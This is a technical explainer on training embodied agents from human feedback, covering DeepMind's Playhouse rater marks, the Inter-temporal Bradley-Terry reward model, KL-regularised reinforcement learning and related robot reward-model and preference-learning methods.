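The instructions gave the example of asking the solver to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom. Raters might give positive marks when the solver picked up the duck, moved into the bedroom, and placed it on the shelf. They might give negative marks if the solver picked up something else, wandered into another room, put the duck somewhere other than the shelf, said irrelevant words, or knocked over other objects.

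When an instruction involved dialogue, raters marked everything the solver said. A solver that answered a question wrongly and then corrected itself got a negative mark followed by a positive one. Relevant questions counted as progress, so a solver asked to put a ball in a box got a positive mark for asking whether the person meant the white ball or the red one.

These criteria cover some of the clumsiness that success labels miss. A solver that knocks over a lamp on its way to the shelf still completes the request, but a rater can mark the moment the lamp falls. But the criteria don't mention speed. A solver that stands still for ten seconds before setting off has not clearly done anything wrong, so the rater may not mark the delay.

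Raters gave about 14 marks per five-minute episode, or one every 21 seconds. A typical Playhouse episode has about four instructions, so each instruction received three or four marks, whereas a success label would provide one. The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, about three and a half years of play.

The team interpreted each mark as a comparison between the situations just before and just after it. If a rater gives a positive mark as the solver picks up the duck, the team assumes the rater prefers the later situation. A negative mark means the opposite. The room, the request and the person making it are the same in both situations, so raters never have to compare different tasks in different rooms. They don't have to choose a scale either, but they can only show that one mistake is worse than another by adding more marks.

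### Whose behaviour the raters marked

The team had raters mark episodes of the agent's own behaviour, which the team wanted to improve, as well as episodes in which people played with people and episodes in which a person could take over from the agent. The choice of recordings matters because a reward model trained on these judgements is reliable mainly for behaviour similar to what the raters saw.

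Recordings of people playing together typically contain long stretches of good behaviour. These help because if an agent rarely finishes building a tower, a reward model trained only on its attempts would have little basis for recognising success. Recordings of people playing with the agent show the agent's own mistakes, including ones that people rarely make.

In the takeover episodes, a person called the co-pilot saw what the agent saw, took over when it was failing, and completed the task before handing back control. The same recording therefore contained a mistake and its correction, made in the same room and for the same request. For example, a rater could mark when the agent grabbed the wrong duck and, seconds later, when the co-pilot picked up the right one.

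While the co-pilot was in control, the software blocked the agent's actions and fed the co-pilot's actions into the agent's network as if they were the agent's own, so when the agent regained control, its memory matched what its body had done. The recordings also included who was in control at each step.

A takeover is a sign that the co-pilot thought the agent was failing, even though the co-pilot was there to help the agent and not to rate it. The team used takeovers to find difficult situations for later tests. Other signals in people's ordinary behaviour are harder to interpret. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, people tended to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, so a weak agent might complete many requests because it was given easier ones.

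### How far raters agree

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, 87.56% of individual success labels for human solvers matched the majority verdict. Agreement was 91.88% for human setters, whom raters judged on whether their instruction suited the prompt and the room.

The agreement figure for human solvers is less impressive than it looks, because they succeeded in over 90% of episodes. A rater who answered "success" every time without watching would probably have matched the majority about as often as the real raters did. Each rater's own vote also counted towards the majority, which raises the agreement a little. Agreement was similar on episodes played by agents, which is more reassuring because agents failed much more often.

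*Balanced accuracy* avoids the first problem. It averages the share of successes and the share of failures that raters identify correctly, so someone who always answers "success" scores 50%. In the team's later evaluation work, raters scored close to 90% on episodes whose correct labels the team already knew.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the requests. The team reviewed 100 human attempts at their test scenarios that raters had labelled as failures. They traced 59 to the players, who had run out of time, been imprecise, struggled with the controls or not tried. They attributed the other 41 to the rating: 11 were mistakes, 15 came from overly strict standards, and 15 from ambiguity. For example, raters disagreed about whether an object was pink or off-white, and some rejected a row of potted plants because the pots were lying on their sides. A weak agent would fail more often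 than people do, so rating errors would probably account for a smaller share of its failure labels.

These figures all concern success labels. Marks leave more room for disagreement, because raters choose which moments to mark as well as how to judge them, but the team did not publish a comparable agreement rate for marks. Most of the data could not have been used to calculate one, because the team mostly had raters mark more episodes instead of checking the same ones twice. Episodes had an average of 1.2 raters, so at most a fifth had more than one.

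## How judgements become a reward

Raters marked only a few moments of each recorded episode, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, including in new episodes that nobody has watched. The DeepMind team therefore trained a reward model to predict which moments of an episode raters would prefer, and calculated the agent's reward from the model's output.

### The Bradley–Terry model

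A preference is a choice between two things, and a reward is a number. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that connects the two. It gives each item a utility U, and a person who compares A with B prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(U(A)-U(B)\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(A)-U(B))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal utility, people choose A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The model therefore allows for people who disagree or make mistakes.

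To learn utilities from choices, researchers train a network that takes in an item and outputs its utility as a number. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If nine people in ten prefer laying a book on a shelf to dropping it there, this loss is lowest when the two utilities differ by ln 9, or about 2.2.

Adding 5 to every utility would change none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between utilities. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) adds that learned utilities are meaningful only as a ranking of items like those people compared in training.

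### Comparing two moments of one episode

The *Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry* (IBT) model compares an episode up to one moment with the same episode up to a later moment. The network receives all the images and dialogue up to each moment, because success depends on what was requested. For example, a duck on a shelf is a success only if someone asked for it to be there.

The algorithm goes through all pairs of moments in an episode. It computes the utility u₁ at the earlier moment and u₂ at the later one, and chooses a loss according to the marks in between:

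| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(u₂ − u₁) | Utility rises |
| Only negative | −ln σ(u₁ − u₂) | Utility falls |
| None | C(u₂ − u₁)² | Utility stays level |
| Both kinds | None | The algorithm ignores the pair |

The constant C sets the weight of the unmarked pairs. These losses follow the pseudocode in the appendix of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The equation in the paper's main text has the two utilities in the opposite order and no minus sign.

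Suppose a setter asks the solver to put a duck on the shelf. The solver picks up the duck, which earns a positive mark, then drops it on the floor, which earns a negative one. The reward model gives a utility of 0 before the pick-up, 1.2 while the solver holds the duck, and 0.4 after the drop. The utility rises by 1.2 at the pick-up, so the loss for that pair of moments is −ln σ(1.2) = 0.263. It falls by 0.8 at the drop, so the loss for that pair is −ln σ(0.8) = 0.371. If the utility had wrongly fallen by 1.2 at the pick-up, the loss there would have been 1.463.

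The algorithm ignores the pair that runs from before the pick-up to after the drop because it contains both kinds of mark. The rater approved of the pick-up and disapproved of the drop, but never judged whether the solver ended up better off than it started. The utility is 0 before the pick-up and 0.4 after the drop, so the episode still counts as a slight improvement. That result depends on how large a rise the network learned for pick-ups and how large a fall it learned for drops.

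The size of these changes depends partly on how consistently raters mark an event. Suppose, for simplicity, that C = 1 and there is a single pair of moments around each event. If half of the raters mark a pick-up as positive and the rest leave it unmarked, the loss is lowest when utility rises by 0.22. If nine in ten mark it, the loss is lowest at a rise of 1.1, five times as large. An obvious but minor step can therefore earn more reward than an important one that raters often miss. The paper lists as a limitation that its approach treats every mark as equally important.

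If a rater marks a serious mistake twice, the loss stays the same for pairs of moments that span both marks, but pairs that span only one of them now also require a fall.

The penalty on unmarked pairs keeps the utility from drifting while nothing happens. It also means that the network learns from the absence of a mark, whereas TAMER and COACH, the methods for live feedback described earlier, learn nothing from a trainer's silence. This is easier to justify with recordings, because raters can go back if they miss something. But if a rater overlooks real progress, the penalty trains the network to keep the utility flat there.

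### Whether comparisons have to stay within an episode

IBT compares moments only within one episode. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) questions a similar restriction for language models, where people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The theory doesn't require the prompts to match. Under the paper's assumptions, answers to different prompts also differ more in quality, on average, than answers to the same prompt, so the better one should be easier to pick out.

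That analysis assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on how much the two items differ in quality. DeepMind was concerned that an easier request or a tidier room might influence a rater, and a larger difference in quality wouldn't prevent that. So the theoretical result shows that comparing across episodes is permissible, but not that raters in the Playhouse could do it well.

Because comparisons are made only within episodes, they give no direct reason to think that a utility of 2 in one episode is better than a utility of 1 in another. The reward therefore must not depend on the utility at which an episode starts.

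### Rewarding changes in utility

The team rewarded each step by the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where x with subscript t is the episode up to step t. In the duck example, the solver receives +1.2 for the pick-up and −0.8 for the drop. These add up to 0.4, the final utility minus the initial one. The same is true of any episode, because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

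$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(x_T) - U(x_0)$$

If the reward were the utility itself, a solver that picked up the duck and stood still would receive 1.2 at every step, or 120 over 100 steps. When the reward is the change in utility between steps, the solver receives 1.2 once and then nothing until it makes more progress.

Using differences in utility as rewards also helps prevent the positive reward cycles that occurred in earlier methods, in which an agent repeats an action that a trainer praised. If putting the duck down returns the utility to 0, the solver loses the 1.2 it gained by picking it up, so repeating the pick-up gains nothing overall. This works only if the utility falls when the solver puts the duck down. The utility depends on the whole episode so far, so a badly trained reward model could raise it at every pick-up and never lower it. The rewards would still add up to the final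 utility minus the initial one, but the final utility would be far too high.

The rewards cancel exactly only when early and late ones count equally. The team's training algorithm multiplied a reward by 0.96 for each step of delay, so a reward 17 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one. If the solver drops the duck 17 steps after picking it up, the total becomes 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 0.4. Discounting therefore reduces the penalty for a later mistake. It also makes earlier progress worth more, which gives the agent a reason to hurry even though the raters' instructions didn't mention speed.

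### How this differs from reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers use a similar formula in *potential-based shaping*, a way to give an agent hints during a long task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a programmer can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to a task's own reward without changing which policy is best. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state, such as how close the robot is to the shelf. A good potential speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it down but leaves the goal unchanged.

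The Playhouse agent had no underlying task reward. Its only reward from people's judgements was the change in utility, so a mistake in the utility could change which behaviour was best. The team also could not have used the shaping formula on its own. With a bounded utility in place of Φ, the discounted total over a very long episode would be close to −U(x₀) whatever the agent did, so the agent would have had almost nothing to learn.

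In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a learned estimate of progress to shape the reward in robot tasks. They warn that simply adding such estimates to the reward can make a robot pursue the intermediate steps at the expense of the task, and designed their method to leave the best policy unchanged. This protection requires a separate way to tell whether the robot has finished. A request to put a ball close to a box has no such check, so human judgement has to determine whether the robot has succeeded as well as reward its progress.

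### What the team trained the reward model on

The reward model used the same kind of network as the agent, with one extra output for the utility, so the team could start it from the parameters of the BC agent. That agent, trained by imitation alone, could already recognise ducks and shelves and follow many requests. The reward model therefore only had to learn from the marks how to judge what it saw.

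The team trained the reward model with the IBT loss and two others of equal weight: the cloning loss on recordings of people, and the contrastive loss for matching images to instructions. They found that both additional losses improved the model. Predicting people's next actions probably helps because a network has to represent what a request calls for in order to predict how someone will respond to it.

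The team also created artificial failures. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they made a negative example by replacing either the setter's instruction with one from another episode or something the solver said. A recording of someone fetching a duck could become a failed attempt to count the chairs. The images stayed the same, so the network couldn't do well by rating every pick-up a success regardless of the request.

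Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, measured how much artificial failures help a reward model for robots. Their model watches a video of an attempt and scores the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most of their videos showed successful demonstrations, so they paired some with instructions that the robot had carried out only partly or not at all, and cut others off before the robot finished. The smaller version had an average error of 0.845 points. Without the shortened videos the error rose to 1.075, and without either kind of artificial failure it rose to 1.450.

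However, artificial failures made almost no difference on the test videos from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that human evaluators had scored. The error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. The training data already contained real failures from RoboArena, and artificial failures seem to help most where real ones are missing. They may therefore have helped less in Playhouse, where the data included many real mistakes by the agent.

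DeepMind gives a few examples of the rewards on episodes kept out of training. When a person asked for a row of yellow fruits, the agent received a positive reward for picking up a yellow fruit and a negative one for grabbing a red fruit. When the team replaced the agent's correct answers to questions with wrong ones, the reward turned negative, but less so for a plausible wrong answer than for an incoherent one. These examples show that the reward could depend on the request, but not how often it agreed with raters.

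### Predicting the marks directly

The team also tried a simpler design, an *autoregressive* reward model, which predicts each mark partly from the marks before it. At every step, the model gave the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. To train the agent, the team sampled from these probabilities and used the result (+1, −1 or 0) as the reward.

The autoregressive model resembles the older approach of treating feedback as reward. It used the same network, starting parameters, extra losses and artificial failures as IBT, so the comparison isolates the way the team modelled the marks. In preliminary experiments, agents trained with the autoregressive model did better than the BC agent but significantly worse than those trained with IBT.

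The paper does not explain the gap. It may be partly due to timing, since raters make only about one mark every 320 steps and could reasonably click a few steps earlier or later. The autoregressive model has to predict the exact step, while IBT uses only the fact that the mark falls between two moments, so a small shift makes no difference for most pairs.

Another possible reason is that the sampled positive and negative marks don't have to cancel out. An agent that picked up a duck, put it down and picked it up again could receive +1 twice, unless the model had also learned to predict a negative mark for putting it down.

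### Labelling progress on robots

Several groups have built similar models for real robots since 2025. Most predict *progress*, or how much of a task the robot has completed, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can label a successful demonstration without human judgements by assuming that the robot is halfway through the task when the video is half over. But a robot that drops a towel loses progress while the video keeps running. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that when elapsed time and task state diverge, the predictions of most progress models it evaluated track elapsed time.

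*Event2Reward* (2026) takes its time-based labels only from successful recordings. For other recordings, it trains the model on how progress in one observation should relate to progress in another.

The closest recent parallel to DeepMind's marks is in *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where people label intervals of a robot recording as progressing, regressing or stagnant. A network learns to predict these labels and, through a separate output, to recognise when the task is finished. Adding up the predicted changes, with the finished task fixed at 1, gives a progress curve that can fall as well as rise. Stagnation has its own label in *ARM*, whereas an unmarked stretch in DeepMind's data could mean either that nothing had changed or that the rater hadn't marked a change.

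Mao and colleagues tested this with a two-armed robot that had to take a towel from a pile, fold it and put it in a box. They used the progress curve to weight the cloning loss, so that steps with more progress counted for more and regressions for little or nothing. All the policies learned from the same 972 recordings:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 62.1% |
| Weights from an earlier reward model, which divides the task into stages | 78.5% |
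| Weights from the new reward model, same weighting method | 92.3% |
| Weights from the new reward model, new weighting method | 99.4% |

The gain from 78.5% to 92.3% reflects a different reward network as well as the new labels, and all the results come from one task. An annotator could produce the new labels for 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when dividing recordings into stages.

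Tan and colleagues also trained their model on changes between two situations, but measured each change relative to the distance left or covered. People chose key frames that divided each demonstration into steps. The model then learned to predict a forward change as a share of the distance left, and a backward change as a share of the distance covered. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 is a change of +0.5, because the robot has covered half of the remaining 0.6, and falling from 0.7 to 0.35 is −0.5. Progress calculated from these changes always stays between 0 and 1, whereas an IBT utility has no built-in limits.

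The training set contained 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video. Tan and colleagues used the model to train a policy on a new task. After one demonstration, the policy's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour on the robot.

### Learning from failed attempts

Progress labels based on time don't work for failures, because a failed attempt doesn't end with a progress of 1. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore added comparisons between attempts. They collected more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, and based the comparisons on three assumptions rather than asking anyone for new preferences: a successful demonstration is better than a failure at the same task, a video of the requested task is better than one of a different task, and a video running forwards is better than one that rewinds.

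They tested whether the model's final rewards correctly ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the training data also included failed attempts.

On successful videos, even the version trained with progress labels alone predicted steadily rising progress, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time. A reward model can therefore track progress closely when the behaviour is good and still be poor at telling good behaviour from bad. It needs to tell them apart because an agent in training often fails.

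*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer human judgements than DeepMind. One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts by a humanoid robot, considering smoothness and safety as well as success. For each attempt, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, produced 12 candidate sequences of rewards. *CLIFT* chose one sequence per attempt so that the total rewards agreed with as many of the expert's preferences as possible, then trained a reward model on the chosen sequences.

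After two rounds of practice with this reward model, success rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate between the robot's hands. But the selection may not have filtered the candidates strictly, because 12 sequences for each attempt in a pair give 144 combinations, and only one has to agree with the expert. The improvement may come more from the vision-language model's scores and the researchers' detailed instructions to it than from the 100 preferences.

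Lee and colleagues directly compared rewards from a learned model with rewards from a person. They trained a robot arm by reinforcement learning on two tasks, with a reward at the end of each attempt, and tested each policy 20 times. When a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded, training raised the success rate from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. When the larger version of their reward model scored the attempts instead, the success rates reached 50% and 80%.

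## How the agent is trained on the reward without losing what it copied

A reward model's score covers only part of what the agent learned by imitation. The score depends on whether a duck reaches the shelf, and much less on how well the agent walks round a sofa or puts together an English sentence. An agent trained on the score alone could lose those skills, so researchers usually train it to earn more reward while staying close to the policy it learned by imitation.

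### The price of departing from imitation

For a single choice among actions, let π₀ be the policy after imitation and r(a) the reward for action a. The new policy π should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new policy from the imitation policy, and multiplying it by β gives the *KL penalty*. A larger β penalizes departures from the imitation policy more heavily.

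To find the best policy, consider the candidate

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Some algebra turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\right]$$

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy, so only the KL divergence between a policy and the candidate affects which policy is best. That divergence is smallest when the two match, so the candidate is the best policy. It gives each action a probability proportional to its imitation probability times exp(reward/β).

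Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In their interpretation, the imitation policy is literally a prior, as the term "behavioural prior" suggests. The exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the new policy is the posterior.

In the earlier example of people shelving a book, rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and β = 0.5 give:

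| Action | Imitation | Reward | Multiplier | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | +1 | 7.39 | 97.4% |
| Fumble and recover | 15% | 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Wrong object | 5% | −1 | 0.14 | 0.1% |

The agent now makes no errors over four independent steps 90% of the time, compared with 41% for the people it copied. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 already achieved 86% without any human judgments, so this example is a weak argument for feedback.

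In the other example, 60% of people dropped the book onto the shelf and 40% laid it down. If raters give −1 to dropping and +1 to laying down, training with the same β raises laying down from 40% to 97%. Low-temperature sampling can't do this, because it makes dropping, already the more common action, even more frequent. The result depends on β, and at β = 5 the two actions would be about equally common.

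Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two approaches on small language models solving maths problems. They used the same reinforcement learning algorithm throughout, but rewarded either correct final answers or answers to which the original model assigned a high probability. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 66.9% on a standard set of 500 problems when trained on correctness. When trained on probability, it peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%.

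Mittal and colleagues trace the collapse to length, since shorter answers tend to be more probable. The household agent that never starts moving at temperature zero fails in a similar way. On harder competition problems, methods that favour probable answers without any training did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness did best. The rewards came from checking answers rather than from people, but the results show that training on the quality of answers can improve on favouring the most probable ones.

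### Why not maximise the reward alone?

With β = 0, the best policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. In language models, it makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

Suppose a person asks the agent to bring any toy, and the reward model gives a duck 1.00 and a ball 0.99. Without a penalty, the agent always brings the duck. With a penalty of β = 0.5, the difference in reward shifts the odds by 2%, so the agent keeps roughly the variety that people showed.

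Variety isn't always useful. Korbak and colleagues grant that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, and the same could hold for shelving a book. For tasks whose answers a program can check, Mittal and colleagues cite several projects that improved language models without any penalty. The penalty matters more when the reward is a learned estimate of human judgement, because that estimate becomes less reliable as the agent moves further from behaviour that raters have seen.

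The percentages above assume a single decision, but a household task takes many. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) defines the agent's objective in such tasks as maximising the discounted sum of its reward minus a penalty at each step. The formula for the best policy has the same form, except that it uses each action's long-run value, including later rewards and penalties, instead of the immediate reward.

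The formula multiplies imitation probabilities, so an action with a probability of zero stays at zero however good it is. Neural networks rarely assign exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. If an action has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and every other action has a reward of 0, training at β = 0.5 raises its probability to only about seven in a million. The agent would also have to try the action before it could earn any reward for it.

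### What the Playhouse agent optimised

DeepMind's team didn't rely mainly on a KL penalty. They started the BC+RL agent from the parameters of the BC agent and then trained it on several losses at once. According to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the weights were:

| Loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cloning, movement | 1 |
| Cloning, language | 5 |
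| Matching images to instructions | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, movement | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, language | 0.1 |
| Predicting future reward | 1 |
| KL penalty on when to speak | 0.001 |

Half of each training batch came from recordings of people playing together, and the cloning and matching losses applied to that half. The reinforcement learning losses applied to the other half, which came from the agent's own practice.

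The reinforcement learning algorithm was *V-trace*. The agent has an extra output that predicts the discounted reward still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than predicted and less likely if it turns out worse. Many simulators run in parallel to generate experience, often with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. V-trace corrects for this by giving actions more weight, up to a limit, when the current policy is more likely to take them than the old copy was.

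The team found that only the policy's choice of when to speak needed the KL penalty. This choice may be especially sensitive because speech is rare. If an agent makes 1,125 decisions in a five-minute episode and speaks at 0.5% of them, it speaks about six times. Raising that chance to 2% is a small change at each decision, but the agent would then speak more than 20 times.

Everywhere else, the cloning loss kept the agent close to human behaviour. This loss minimises the forward KL, whereas the KL penalty in the formula above is a reverse KL, which averages over the new policy's actions. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes penalties based on each. Under the reverse KL, the agent can drop a behaviour completely and incur only a limited penalty, which is not possible under the cloning loss.

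Cloning therefore makes copied mistakes harder to remove. If a cloning loss of weight 0.5 replaces the KL penalty in the book example, the best policy is clean 93.7% of the time, fumbles 5.3% and takes the wrong object 1.0%, which is nine times as often as with the KL penalty. In the other example, the probability of laying the book down rises to 87% instead of 97%.

In the Playhouse, the two losses also applied to different situations, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. The benefit of the cloning loss is that it keeps training the agent on skills that its practice episodes may rarely require. It also doesn't rule out actions that nobody demonstrated, if their reward is high enough.

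### Practising with a recorded setter

The agent needs a setter, someone who gives it requests, while it practises. Practising with live people was impractical because most reinforcement learning algorithms need too much data and are too unstable, so the team mainly used setter replay, which they had introduced in 2020. They drew an episode from their database, rebuilt the house as it was at the start, and replayed the human setter's movements and words step by step while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored the agent's behaviour.

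A replayed setter can't respond to the agent. If the agent asks whether the setter means the white ball or the red one, it gets an answer only if the original solver happened to ask the same thing at about the same time. Under the raters' instructions, such a question counted as progress, so the agent could earn reward for asking without learning to use the reply. The agent can also practise only on recorded requests, and each one arrives at its recorded moment, even if the agent is still working on the previous one.

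The team tried replacing the recordings with a *trained setter*, an agent cloned from people giving instructions, whose parameters stayed fixed while the solver learned. Such a setter can react to the solver, but its requests have to be coherent, possible in that particular house, and varied, which is hard to learn by imitation. The setter cloned in 2020 often mentioned objects that weren't in the room.

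By 2022 the approach worked better. Solvers that had practised with trained setters did as well in live play with people as solvers that had practised with replayed setters. Those that had practised with trained setters did significantly worse on 162 test scenarios, which the team drew from episodes where people were trying to find requests the agent would struggle with, but they did just as well on an easier set.

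The team suspected that the difficulty of the requests caused the difference. That fits what we would expect from imitation, since a setter cloned from ordinary play mostly makes ordinary requests and gives the solver little practice on hard ones.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The discount of 0.96 limits how much the agent gains from planning ahead. The weights on successive rewards (1, 0.96, 0.96² and so on) add up to 25, so the effective horizon is about 25 steps.

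The length of the horizon in seconds depends on what counts as a step. The BC+RL agent shared the design described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, in which the agent receives a new observation 3.75 times a second and chooses eight movement actions in a row each time. If each set of eight actions is one step, the horizon is about seven seconds, a figure inferred from the two papers. If each movement action were a step, the horizon would be under two seconds.

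Seven seconds is short compared with a typical exchange, which lasts 39 seconds, or about 146 decisions. At the start of such an exchange, a reward at the end would count for about 0.3% of its value, so the agent depends on rewards for intermediate progress, such as picking up the duck or entering the right room.

This can go wrong when progress requires an apparent step back. Suppose the agent has to take a lamp off the shelf to make room for a book. Removing the lamp lowers the utility by 0.5, and placing the book 25 decisions later raises it by 1. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.5 overall. With discounting, the later reward counts for only 0.36, so the agent loses 0.14 and does better to leave the lamp alone. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the related risk that the agent may avoid an action raters have often marked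 as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

Imitation partly compensates for the discounting of later rewards, because the cloning loss has no discount. The cloned agent could already carry out coherent sequences of actions lasting a minute, and it set off for the bedroom because people had done so in the demonstrations, however little the discounted reward at the end was worth.

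### Learning from judgements without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward model, a simulator and a lot of tuning. Several other methods use judgements to change the policy more directly.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

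$$r(a) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta\ln Z$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

Z cancels because it is the same for two answers to the same prompt. The policy now serves as the reward model. In the book example, the probability of clean behaviour rose from 80% to 97.4%, an implied reward of +0.10, and the probability of taking the wrong object fell from 5% to 0.1%, an implied reward of −1.90. The difference is 2, the same as between the rewards of +1 and −1 that produced those probabilities.

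*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported that it matched or beat existing reinforcement learning methods on language models with almost no tuning. The paper left open whether a policy trained this way handles unfamiliar inputs as well as one trained on an explicit reward model. An explicit model also has the practical advantage of being able to score new attempts, as it did during setter replay, while DPO in this form learns only from comparisons people have already made.

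DPO would not have worked with the Playhouse marks, because it needs two different actions taken in the same situation, and each mark compares an earlier moment with a later one.

*Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) extends the idea to behaviour that lasts many steps. It builds on *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which argues that people comparing two stretches of behaviour judge *regret*, meaning how far each fell short of the best available, rather than the total reward each collected. If one robot starts beside the shelf and another starts across the house, and both act perfectly, the nearby one collects more reward in ten seconds, but neither has any regret. In the paper's experiments, the regret model described human preferences better than the total-reward model and led to better policies. COACH, described earlier, rests on a similar view of feedback.

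*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. If the best policy keeps some randomness, the advantage of each action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under that policy. Training can therefore add up the log-probabilities of the actions in each of two stretches of behavior and raise the sum for the preferred one. A version with a KL penalty, restated in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), measures probabilities relative to a reference policy.

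A still simpler method is to imitate only the behaviour that people judged best. The crudest version discards the bad recordings, but a researcher can instead keep every recording and weight each action in the cloning loss. If the weights are e^(r/β), the result is exactly the KL-regularised optimum, so weighted cloning also raises how often the agent lays the book down from 40% to 97%. The robot that learned to fold towels from progress labels used weighted cloning of this general kind. Weighted cloning does not address distribution shift, because the agent never practises.

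The selection can also happen when the agent acts. In *best-of-N* sampling, the agent draws N candidate actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value. With a perfect predictor and seven candidates, it would lay the book down 97% of the time. The policy doesn't change, so the agent has to draw the extra samples at every decision.

An *advantage-conditioned policy* takes a label as an additional input. During training, the label marks whether each action was better or worse than usual. When the agent is in use, the label is always set to "better". By Bayes' rule, the agent then lays the book down every time if the training labels are always right, and 86% of the time if they are right 90% of the time. The agent learns from both good and bad examples, but labeling errors limit how much it can improve.

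### Imitation that leaves room for improvement

These methods mostly adjust the probabilities of actions that the agent already takes. If the recordings don't include a useful action, these methods may have nothing to adjust.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* how often recordings miss an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If a demonstrator lays the book down one time in twenty, ten recordings will miss it 60% of the time. A policy that exactly matches those recordings will never lay the book down, so the agent can't discover that action however long it practises. The researchers proved that in some tasks with too few recordings, there is at least an even chance that no policy restricted to the recorded actions can match the demonstrator.

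Adding random actions everywhere would solve this, but it would also disrupt steps that the agent has learned well. Their method adds variety only where the recordings leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. For a finite set of A actions, it replaces the share of times an action was recorded with

$$\frac{\text{times recorded}+1}{\text{total recordings}+A}$$

With two possible actions and ten recordings of dropping the book, laying it down gets a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, instead of zero. With 1,000 recordings, 50 of which show someone laying it down, it gets 5.1% instead of 5%, so the correction shrinks as the number of recordings grows. The final policy mixes these probabilities with those from ordinary cloning. For robots, whose movements vary continuously, the researchers train many predictors on resampled recordings, then add noise to the recorded actions during training,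 in proportion to how much the predictors' outputs differ.

Across 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the new policy and ordinary cloning started with similar success rates, 23.5% and 22.2%. After 2,000 practice attempts and best-of-N selection, the new policy reached 63.4% and ordinary cloning reached 36.3%. A policy with the same amount of noise added everywhere reached 47.6%. On a real robot trained on ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot, the new policy improved from 7 successes in 20 attempts to 13, while ordinary cloning improved from 3 to 5.

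Most of the benefit seems to come from having better actions to choose between, and less from more informative practice. On one lifting task, practice data from the ordinary policy worked as well as data from the new policy, as long as the new policy supplied the candidate actions. The reward in all these experiments was binary task success, not a human rating of quality. A dataset as large as the Playhouse one would leave fewer gaps, so the method would probably matter there mainly for rare requests.

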